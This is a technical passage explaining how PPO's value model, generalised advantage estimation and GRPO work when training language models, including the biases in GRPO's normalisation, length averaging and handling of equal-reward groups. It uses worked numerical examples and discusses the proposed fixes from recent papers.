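| Value model | A predicted total of future rewards at each position | Yes |
| Reward model | One score for the finished completion | No |
| Reference model | Token probabilities for the same completion | No |

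The value model, which many papers call the critic, supplies the baseline. It is typically a copy of a language model with an output layer that gives one number at each position, and one pass over a finished completion yields all the predictions. A training step runs as follows:

1. The policy writes completions for a batch of prompts, and the trainer stores the probability of each sampled token.
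2. The reward model scores each completion, the reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens, and the value model makes its predictions.
3. The trainer combines these numbers into a reward and an advantage for each token, and a target for each prediction.
4. The trainer splits the batch into minibatches. On each one it takes a gradient step on $L^{\text{CLIP}}$ for the policy and a step on the squared prediction error for the value model.
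5. The trainer discards the batch, and the updated policy writes the next one.

PPO does not need a fifth network for the old policy, because the stored probabilities are enough to compute the ratios. *VAPO*'s ordinary PPO baseline used batches of 8,192 prompts with one completion each, split into minibatches of 512, which gave 16 updates per pass. The value model's learning rate was twice the policy's so that the value model could keep up with the changing policy.

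*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the reward model stays frozen so that the objective does not change during training. The value model must keep learning because it estimates the reward the current policy will get from a given prefix, which changes whenever the policy does. An unfinished proof can have a low value under a weak policy and a high value under a strong one, although the reward model would give the finished proof the same score in both cases.

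With a verifier and no KL penalty, as in many recent experiments on PPO for reasoning, only the policy and the value model remain.

### A reward for every token

The reward model gives one score at the end, but the KL penalty has a natural value at every token, because the log-probability of a completion is a sum over tokens. PPO implementations for language models therefore commonly give token $t$ the reward

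$$r_t = -\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

These rewards add up to the penalised reward $R(x,y)$ of the whole completion. Suppose the policy gave three sampled tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the reference model gave them 0.25, 0.4 and 0.9, and $\beta = 0.1$. The first token gets −0.07 because the policy gave it twice the probability that the reference model did. The second gets +0.07 because the policy gave it half the probability. The third gets only the score, because both models gave it the same probability. The penalty can raise the reward for a single token, as it does for the second, because it is guaranteed to be non-negative only on average.

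Splitting the penalty across tokens also reduces noise. A token cannot affect the rewards of the tokens before it, so its advantage only needs to count the rewards from its own position onwards. For example, a large penalty on the first token does not affect the third token's advantage.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch, measured from the policy that wrote that batch. Over hundreds of batches, the policy could still move far from the starting model. Only the KL penalty discourages this, because it compares the policy with the starting model. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, used a verifier and removed the KL penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero, but kept the clipping.

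### Generalised advantage estimation

It remains to turn rewards and predictions into advantages. Let $V_t$ be the value model's prediction from the prompt and the tokens before $y_t$, with $V_{T+1} = 0$ after the end. One way to judge token $t$ is to wait for the end, add up the rewards from $t$ onwards and subtract $V_t$. The result is right on average but noisy, since it also reflects the luck of all the later tokens. Another way is to look one token ahead and compare the prediction after the token with the one before it:

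$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

This is much less noisy, but it is only as good as the predictions. Between these extremes one can wait $k$ tokens and then rely on the value model for the rest:

$$A_t^{(k)} = r_t + \dots + r_{t+k-1} + V_{t+k} - V_t = \delta_t + \delta_{t+1} + \dots + \delta_{t+k-1}$$

The second equality holds because each intermediate prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) averages these estimates, giving $A_t^{(k)}$ the weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$. When the text ends after $D$ more tokens, the last estimate takes the remaining weight, $\lambda^{D-1}$. The term $\delta_{t+l}$ occurs in every estimate with $k > l$, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$, so the average simplifies to

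$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots + \lambda^{T-t}\delta_T$$

The formula already existed when *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) gave it this derivation and name. The paper's version includes a second parameter that discounts later rewards. Work on language models usually sets this parameter to 1, which means no discount.

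Suppose a three-token completion has a final reward of 1 and no KL penalty, and the predictions before the first, second and third tokens are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The one-step differences are $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$, $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$ and $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$.

| Token | Prediction before it | Advantage, λ = 1 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 | −0.10 |
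| 3 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the differences add up to the final reward minus the prediction, so PPO pushes up the probability of every token in this successful completion. At $\lambda = 0$ it pushes down the probability of the second token, because the predicted chance of success fell after it. If the predictions are accurate, that token was probably a mistake from which the policy recovered, but if they are not, PPO has penalised a good token.

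The effect of the value model's errors depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, the only prediction in the advantage is $V_t$, which depends only on earlier tokens. It is therefore a policy-gradient baseline, and a bad prediction adds noise without changing the average direction of the update. With $\lambda < 1$, the advantage also contains $V_{t+1}$ and later predictions. These depend on the token being judged, so their errors do not cancel on average and they bias the update. Schulman and colleagues (2015) consider such bias worse than noise, because more samples cannot remove it and it can lead the policy to a solution that is not even locally optimal.

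The choice of $\lambda$ matters a lot for long texts, because the final reward enters the advantage of token $t$ with weight $\lambda^{T-t}$. *VAPO* points out that $0.95^{100}$ is about 0.006, so a token 100 places from the end gets almost no direct signal from the final reward. Its advantage consists almost entirely of changes in the value model's predictions over the next few dozen tokens. Setting $\lambda = 0.95$ is common in robot simulations, where it causes little trouble because rewards arrive throughout a run. But in a chain of reasoning of several thousand tokens with one reward at the end, it makes nearly all of the training depend on the value model.

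### The four answers again

Suppose each of the four answers A, B, C and D is a single token, with reference probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so the KL penalty is zero, and a correct value model predicts the mean score, which is 0. The advantages are then 2, 1, 0 and −1 for any $\lambda$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clipped objective stops favoring increases in A's probability at 0.12 and in B's at 0.24, and stops favoring decreases in D's at 0.32. If the probability ratios stopped exactly at the clipping limits in every batch, A's probability would take eight batches to reach its optimal value of 0.43 for $\beta = 1$.

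If the value model wrongly predicts 1.5, B's advantage becomes −0.5, and training on a sample of B lowers B's probability even though B is better than average. Like the effect of any error in a baseline, this averages out over many samples.

An error in the reward model does not average out during training. If the reward model scores B at −0.5 instead of 1, the mean falls to −0.3 and B's advantage is −0.2. PPO then steadily lowers the probability of the second-best answer, even with a perfect value model. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest that such sign flips often cause over-optimisation, and they give less weight to completions whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model.

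### Why the value model is hard to train

The true value of a prefix is the average reward over all the ways the policy might continue it. Training normally samples only one continuation, which either succeeds or fails, and the average changes as the policy learns. Several common practices make the value harder to estimate than it needs to be.

One problem comes from initialising the value model as a copy of the reward model, which projects often do because both turn text into a number. A reward model has learned to score text only at the final token. Yuan and colleagues found that it tends to score unfinished text lower the earlier the text stops, because the text looks less complete. Used as a value model, it produces predictions that rise along the completion regardless of quality, and GAE turns each rise into a positive advantage. If predictions rose by 0.01 per token, every token far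 from the end would get an unearned advantage of 0.2 at $\lambda = 0.95$. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, the bias was largest for early tokens. They blame it for a collapse in output length that began as soon as training did and destroyed the long reasoning the model had started with.

Another is the value model's target, which many implementations set to $A_t + V_t$, with the same $\lambda$ as for the policy. For $\lambda < 1$, this target includes the value model's own earlier predictions, and the final reward's weight shrinks with distance, as it does in the advantages. When Qi and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.99$, their value model soon explained nearly all the variance in its targets. This normally indicates a good fit, but the model was mostly reproducing its own earlier predictions, and policy training remained unstable.

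Setting $\lambda = 1$ for the target removes that circularity but gives every token in a completion the same target, the final reward $R$. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with a verifier. To check the value model's predictions, they stopped completions partway, sampled many continuations from the same point and counted how often these succeeded. The success rate could jump sharply from one reasoning step to the next while the predictions stayed nearly flat, and sometimes the two moved in opposite directions. In a maze game where they could compare predictions with the true values, the predictions became flatter as the maze grew.

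Their explanation starts from an identity. If $\bar V$ is the mean of the predictions over a completion and $\mathrm{Var}(V)$ is their variance, the average squared error equals

$$(\bar V - R)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(V)$$

The last term penalises any variation in the predictions within a completion, including variation that reflects real progress. For the predictions 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 with a final reward of 1, the loss is 0.417, of which 0.016 comes from variation between the predictions. Neighbouring positions also share almost all their text, so their gradients are nearly identical and pull their predictions together.

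With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the prediction that minimises the squared error is still the true average reward for each prefix, including any jumps from one prefix to the next. The identity therefore does not imply that predictions must be flat. They are flat because the network fails to learn the jumps from limited data, which may be fixable. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) likewise attributes the instability of value models to optimisation.

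### Repairs

Most of the proposed fixes come from experiments with verifiers on mathematics, code or puzzles, where completions are long and rewards are 0 or 1. It is less clear how well they work with learned rewards on shorter texts.

**Pretraining the value model.** Before starting PPO, Yuan and colleagues freeze the policy, sample from it and train the value model on final rewards until its error settles. The error fell quickly at first and then more slowly. They interpret the fast phase as learning the range of the rewards and the slow phase as learning which tokens help. Pretraining for 100 steps worked better than 50 or 150, and they suspect the 150-step run overfit. *VAPO* uses 50 steps. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from such a warm-up on a set of 1,460 problems but included a short one in their larger runs.

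**Separate λ for the policy and the value model.** Yuan and colleagues also set $\lambda = 1$ for the value model's targets and keep 0.95 for the policy's advantages. They argue that fitting predictions by squared error tolerates noisy targets, while the policy gradient suffers more from noise. Their claim that the policy can use an arbitrary value function without extra bias is too strong. Their derivation removes $V_t$, the subtracted baseline, but the later predictions stay in the advantage and bias the update whenever they are wrong. Separate settings help by making the predictions more accurate.

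**Adapting λ to length.** *VAPO* sets the policy's value to

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

for a completion of $l$ tokens. The sum $1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots$ is then about $\alpha l$, so the window over which later differences count grows in proportion to the text. VAPO uses $\alpha = 0.05$. For 10,000 tokens this gives $\lambda = 0.998$, and a token 500 places from the end keeps 37% of the final reward, compared with practically nothing at $\lambda = 0.95$. The first token is another matter. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, show that its weight on the final reward is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at any length, which for VAPO's setting is about two billionths. VAPO therefore still relies on the value model for most of the text. Qi and colleagues' choice of $\alpha = 0.4$ raises the weight to 8%, and the largest setting Wei and colleagues test, 1.5, raises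 it to 51%. The formula also breaks down for short texts: at $\alpha = 0.05$ it gives zero or less for completions of 20 tokens or fewer, so an implementation needs a floor.

**Keeping predictions and advantages in scale.** A value model's usual output layer can predict any number, including values above 1 when the reward is at most 1. Qi and colleagues pass the output through a scaled arctangent that keeps it within the reward's range. A reward model's scores have no fixed range, so a trainer would have to impose one to use this method. Qi and colleagues also stop rescaling the advantages in each batch to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which many PPO implementations do. Near the end of training, true advantages are small, and updates should shrink too. Rescaling enlarges what remains, much of it noise, back to a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the batch mean can also turn a small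 positive advantage negative.

**Extra information for the value model.** The trainer discards the value model after training, so the value model can use information that the policy won't have, such as a reference solution. According to *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), the update stays unbiased at $\lambda = 1$ if the extra information is independent of the current token, given the text so far. A reference solution meets this condition, as do other completions for the same prompt and their rewards, but the completion's own later tokens and reward do not. If the value model received that reward, it could predict it perfectly, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

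Giving the value model a reference answer can make its prediction task far easier. In one of Venkatraman and colleagues' tests, the policy filled in a Sudoku grid one cell at a time. The value model would have had to solve much of the puzzle to tell whether a partial grid could still be completed, but it was given the solved grid and only had to compare the two. Questions of taste have no reference answer, but other completions and their scores are available under any reward. Those were the only extra input in Venkatraman and colleagues' test on predicting what programs do. Making the value model too good on the training problems can be risky. When Qi and colleagues supplied the reference answers for their small problem set, accuracy on held-out problems rose faster but also began to fall sooner.

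**Changing what the value model learns from.** To address flat predictions, Li and colleagues apply the value loss at only a few widely spaced tokens per completion, three in their main experiments. The squared error, measured against repeated continuations, fell by 36% at 30% of the way through the text and by 21% at 90%. *TPPO* (2026) instead makes each prediction a running sum of per-token contributions, passed through a sigmoid, so the network directly learns how much each token changes the prediction. This model predicted the direction of change correctly only two to three percentage points more often than a standard value model with the same loss. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) tries a generative value model in place of the usual network, which outputs a number at each position.

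*VAPO* also makes three changes unrelated to the value model's accuracy. First, it gives every token in a batch equal weight in the loss. Earlier implementations averaged the loss within each completion and then across completions, so a token in a 10,000-token completion counted a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token completion. Second, it adds the supervised loss on correct completions, with a weight of 0.1, which amounts to adding a little rejection-sampling fine-tuning to PPO. Third, it samples 16 completions for each of 512 prompts instead of one for each of 8,192, so that the batch includes both correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem.

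When several completions are sampled per prompt, the average reward of the other completions can also serve as a baseline, without a value model. TETHER, a method from Venkatraman and colleagues, uses a weighted mean of this average and the value model's prediction, with the weight chosen to best predict the rewards. When the value model is poor, the weight shifts toward the average, and all the tokens in a completion get nearly the same advantage.

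## How GRPO works and where its estimate is biased

GRPO drops the value model and uses the mean score of several completions for the same prompt as the baseline. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They dropped the value model because it is usually about as large as the policy, and so takes a lot of memory and computation, and because it is hard to train when only the last token earns a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a later paper from the same company, adds that a model often revises or contradicts its earlier steps in a long chain of reasoning, which makes the final reward even harder to predict from a partial text.

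### The objective

For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ completions $y_1, \dots, y_G$, which receive the scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Every token of completion $i$ gets the same advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training then maximises

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t}\big(C_{i,t} - \beta D_{i,t}\big)\right]$$

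$$C_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

$$D_{i,t} = u_{i,t} - \log u_{i,t} - 1, \qquad u_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid\cdot)}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid\cdot)}$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in completion $i$, and $C_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped term for one token, which uses the probability ratio $\rho_{i,t}$. The term $D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference model.

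GRPO is now best known from training with verifiers, but Shao and colleagues used a learned reward model. They argued that comparing completions for the same prompt suits such a model because it is trained on such comparisons. They used about 144,000 questions, sampled 64 completions of up to 1,024 tokens for each, and set $\beta = 0.04$. They made only one update per batch, so the clipping had no effect. Accuracy rose from the starting model's 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. These figures do not compare GRPO with PPO.

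Shao and colleagues also describe an iterative version of GRPO, which keeps training the reward model on the policy's new completions, mixed with 10% of older data. At the start of each round, the current policy becomes the new reference model.

### The KL term in the loss

PPO subtracts a KL penalty from each token's reward, so the penalty passes through the advantages. GRPO keeps it out of the advantages and puts it directly in the loss, with a different estimator. For the three tokens used earlier to illustrate PPO's penalty, the two estimates are:

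| Token | Policy | Reference model | PPO's estimate | GRPO's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Over many samples from the policy the two have the same mean, because $u$ averages to 1. GRPO's estimate is never negative.

$D$ is an unbiased estimate of the divergence, but its gradient is a biased estimate of the divergence's gradient. With the sampled tokens held fixed, the gradient of $D$ is $(1-u)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Averaged over the policy's next tokens, this is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the divergence with the two models swapped. The two divergences nearly agree while the models are close. When the models are further apart, the swapped divergence heavily penalizes the policy for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the reference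 model. If the policy gives a token probability 0.001, the reference model gives it 0.1 and the policy samples it, the factor $1-u$ is −99.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives another reason for moving the penalty. PPO maximises the total reward, and its penalties add up over the tokens, which may discourage long answers. Suppose the log-ratio averages 0.05 per token and $\beta$ is 0.001. A completion of 1,000 tokens then loses 0.05 of its reward and one of 10,000 tokens loses 0.5, half the value of a correct answer. GRPO divides by the length, so both lose the same amount. This departs from the standard objective, which, like PPO, penalises the divergence of the whole completion. GRPO's version helps when a task needs long reasoning, but a penalty that grows with length could be useful when the reward model favours wordy replies.

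DeepSeek's team lowered $\beta$ to 0.001 for R1, sampled 16 completions per question and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The policy could therefore move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. Some later projects that used verifiers removed the KL term.

### The group mean as a baseline

Suppose a group contains the answers A, B, C and D once each, with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.12, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The true mean score at the reference probabilities is 0, which is also C's score, so C's true advantage is zero. GRPO still lowers C's probability, because this group includes A, which the policy writes only 10% of the time. In a group of two Cs and two Ds, the mean would be −0.5, and GRPO would raise C's probability.

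Errors like these cancel on average if the baseline is independent of the completion whose score it adjusts. The group mean does not quite meet this condition, since it includes that completion's own score. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an identity that shows how little this matters. Let $b_i$ be the mean score of the other $G-1$ completions. Then

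$$r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G) = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

For C, the others average 0.67, and three quarters of −0.67 is −0.5. The leave-one-out mean $b_i$ is a valid baseline, so subtracting the group mean gives a gradient that on average has the right direction but is 25% smaller with four completions and less than 2% smaller with 64. A higher learning rate makes up for this. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) uses $b_i$ directly.

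### What the U-statistic result proves

Subtracting $b_i$ amounts to comparing completion $i$ with each of the others in turn. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use this to rewrite the gradient estimate as an average over all pairs in the group:

$$\hat g = \binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_i - r_j)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)\big)$$

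Each pair raises the probability of the better completion and lowers that of the worse one, in proportion to the gap between their scores. Statisticians call an average of this form a U-statistic, and Hoeffding's 1948 theory splits its error into two parts. The larger part equals the error of an oracle method that uses the prompt's exact expected score as its baseline, and its mean square shrinks as $1/G$. The remainder comes from estimating that expected score, and its mean square shrinks as $1/G^2$. With large groups, GRPO's gradient is therefore about as accurate as the oracle's.

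This result assumes bounded rewards and fresh samples from the current policy. It also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, the probability ratios and the KL term. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, for large groups, no baseline that depends only on the prompt gives a smaller error, assuming that the squared length of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is uncorrelated with the reward for any given prompt. Under these assumptions, large groups make a prompt-level value model unnecessary. The comparison doesn't cover PPO's value model, which supplies a different baseline at each token and could still do better if it is accurate.

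In a test with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 500 arithmetic questions, the error was close to the oracle's with groups of 8 and almost indistinguishable from it with groups of 32 or 64.

The results about the trained policy need stronger assumptions. One is that the gradient is large whenever the policy is far from the best achievable reward. This is doubtful for language models, because a policy that almost never solves a problem is far from the best reward but has an expected gradient close to zero.

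Zhou and colleagues also derive a rule for the group size. If each update uses $N$ completions, larger groups mean fewer prompts, and the bound on the error is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(c_1G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G}\right)$$

where the constants depend on the data and the model. The bound is lowest at $G = \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$, whatever the value of $N$. The experiments support this only weakly. On GSM8K, with a verifier and five runs per setting, groups of 32 scored best at every checkpoint except the earliest, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. On MATH, with one run per setting, the best size was 64 for two budgets and 128 for the largest, although the rule predicts the same size for all three.

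In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues add back the parts of GRPO they had left out of their main analysis. When the division by the standard deviation is included, the gradient is a U-statistic only in the limit of large groups, and only if the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards stays above some positive constant.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

With pass-or-fail rewards, the effect of the division has an exact form. If $k$ of the $G$ completions pass, the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Bay and Yearick show that the update for the prompt is then $\sigma$ times a contrast, the mean log-probability gradient of the passing completions minus that of the failing ones. Without the division it is $\sigma^2$ times the same contrast. For a group of eight:

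| Completions that pass | Multiplier with division | Multiplier without |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The division thus gives more weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias. Its variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), omits the division, so its advantage equals RLOO's up to a constant factor.

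Bay and Yearick's identity shows that, for contrasts of equal size, an evenly split group gets a larger GRPO update than a 7–1 group. Dividing by the standard deviation only reduces the ratio between the two updates from 2.3 to 1.5. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, therefore exaggerates when it describes nearly decided prompts as dominating GRPO's updates while evenly split ones barely count. The extra weight on hard prompts can also help. When Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts, each with a single adjustable number in place of a language model, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest prompts, where Dr. GRPO stalled.

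Dividing by the standard deviation is harder to defend with a learned reward. Suppose four completions have scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50. Their standard deviation is 0.007, so their advantages are 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0. Scores of 0, 1, −1 and 0 would give the same advantages. But the gap between the best and worst completions is 0.02 in the first case and 2 in the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the best completion to the worst 50.5% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second. GRPO treats both gaps as equally strong signals. With only two completions per prompt, the advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the scores tie exactly.

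When a reward model is trained on comparisons, the differences between its scores are meaningful but their zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting the group mean removes only the zero point, but dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes the size of the differences, so differences that are only noise can be scaled up to the size of real ones. Implementations often add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this does not solve the problem unless the constant is about as large as the noise in the scores.

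*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual argument for the division, which is that it steadies training when the scale of the rewards differs between problems. The paper uses the division in its experiments with verifiers, but its runs with a learned reward use RLOO, which omits it. Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning more commonly normalises advantages over a whole batch. That puts all prompts on one scale, so answers with nearly equal scores get small advantages compared with answers whose scores clearly differ. Other remedies estimate how far to trust each score.

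### Groups with equal rewards

If every completion in a group has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This is common when a verifier scores each completion as pass or fail. The completions in a group of $G$ all pass or all fail with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the policy's pass rate on the prompt. For groups of eight, this probability is under 1% at a pass rate of 50%, 43% at 90% and 66% at 5%. Using recorded pass rates for the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would all pass or all fail.

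*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. At Big-Math's rate, it would have to sample about 1.8 times as many groups. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns of this extra computation. According to *DAPO*, however, the longest completions usually determine how long sampling takes, and training reached the same accuracy sooner with resampling than without it. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) describes an adaptive version of the resampling that raised training efficiency by 53% over DAPO's.

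DAPO's developers trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a verifier and added one change at a time. The scores are percentages on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring truncated completions | 36 |
| + wider upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for excessive length | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + resampling | 50 |

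Resampling brought the largest gain, but it came last, on top of all the other changes. Its effect on plain GRPO could be different.

In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that a group's mean reward matches the prompt's pass rate on average over all groups, but not once unanimous groups are discarded. With eight completions and a pass rate of 10%, the mean averages 0.10 over all groups and 0.18 over mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that GRPO gives too little credit to correct answers to hard prompts, and they propose giving those prompts more weight.

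The individual advantages are biased, but the direction of the update is not. Groups whose completions all get the same score contribute zero, so discarding them changes only the size of the average update. In the example, a correct answer gets an average advantage of 0.79 before any division, while its true advantage is 0.90. The group mean includes the completion's own score, which shrinks the advantage to 7/8 of its true value, and this happens on easy prompts too. The case for the reweighting therefore rests mainly on its results, and Yang and colleagues report gains on five mathematics benchmarks.

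Exact ties are rare with a learned reward, so a trainer who wants to skip uninformative groups has to set a minimum spread in scores. The skipped groups would still have contributed to the update, so leaving them out can change its average direction.

### Dividing by length

GRPO, unlike VAPO, averages the loss within each completion before averaging across completions, so each token in a long completion counts for less. Liu and colleagues point out that this favours short completions among correct answers and long ones among incorrect answers, because each token of a long wrong answer is penalised less. With a learned reward, it favours short completions among those that score above the group mean and long ones among those that score below it.

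Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length, instead of by the actual length. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group. In a group with a correct answer of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 900, each token has the following weight:

| Method | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.0050 | 0.0006 |
| DAPO | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Dr. GRPO (constant of 1,000) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

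The fixes in Dr. GRPO and DAPO both give all tokens in a group equal weight. Dr. GRPO also gives tokens the same weight across groups, as the policy gradient requires. But in DAPO's formula, a token's weight falls as the group's total length rises.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH problems with rewards from a verifier. Under GRPO, completions kept getting longer even after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect answers on the test benchmarks much shorter, without reducing accuracy. Growing length is therefore weak evidence that a model is learning to reason more thoroughly. The comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging over length, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues found the same averaging in all five open-source PPO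 implementations they examined, so the problem is not limited to GRPO.

### Noisy token ratios

Probability ratios matter only when a trainer makes several updates from one batch. Çağatan and colleagues varied how many times GRPO reused each batch, training Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with a verifier. Training became unstable at about eight passes per batch and collapsed by sixteen in most configurations.

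Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, blame the token ratios for such collapses. Reweighting samples corrects for an outdated policy only as an average over many samples, they argue, whereas GRPO has a single sampled token at each position. The ratios therefore add noise that builds up over long completions. Their method, GSPO, gives the whole completion one ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

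$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i}$$

GSPO clips entire completions instead of individual tokens. Its limits are 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, much narrower than the 0.2 and 0.27 used in the GRPO runs it was compared with. A completion of 1,000 tokens reaches the upper limit when it has become about 1.5 times as likely as before.

The difference is greatest for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks, or experts, for each token. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, about 10% of the experts chosen for a given completion changed after each update, which made the token ratios fluctuate widely. GRPO converged properly only when Zheng and colleagues made the model reuse its earlier choice of experts. GSPO did not need this and reached higher accuracy with the same amount of computation,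 although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens.

The results are more convincing than the explanation for them. Having a single sample per position makes the correction noisy but not invalid, because the average runs over all the positions and completions in a batch. According to *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), token ratios are biased but have low variance, while the ratio of whole-completion probabilities is unbiased but very noisy. GSPO takes a root of the whole-completion ratio, which reduces the noise but also introduces bias.

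*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested whether GSPO needs its ratio as a weight. On the same type of Qwen3 model, a version that kept the clipping but left out the weights had almost the same learning curve, as expected, because a weight within the clipping limits differs from 1 by at most 0.04%. GSPO's benefit probably comes from clipping whole completions.

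### One advantage for every token

GRPO gives every token of a completion the same advantage, even the tokens of a wrong step that the policy later recovers from. In the earlier three-token example, which ended with a reward of 1, PPO's advantages at $\lambda = 1$ were 0.80, 0.50 and 0.60. With a group mean of 0.2 and no division by the standard deviation, GRPO's would be 0.80 for all three. Using the same advantage for every token adds noise but no bias, because completions that contain the wrong step fail more often, so the step becomes less likely over many samples.

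*HISPO* (2026) and *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) criticise GSPO for treating all the tokens of a completion alike, but GRPO assigns credit just as coarsely. GRPO's token ratios, which GSPO replaces, measure how much each token's probability has changed since sampling, not how much the token contributed to the reward.

Finer credit needs finer rewards. Shao and colleagues' step-scored version of GRPO uses a process reward model to score every reasoning step. It pools the step scores of the whole group, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later steps in the same completion. Suppose one completion has two steps that score 0.9 and 0.8, and another has two that score 0.7 and 0.2:

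| Step | Score | Normalised score | Advantage of its tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First completion, step 1 | 0.9 | 0.93 | 1.49 |
| First completion, step 2 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Second completion, step 1 | 0.7 | 0.19 | −1.49 |
| Second completion, step 2 | 0.2 | −1.67 | −1.67 |

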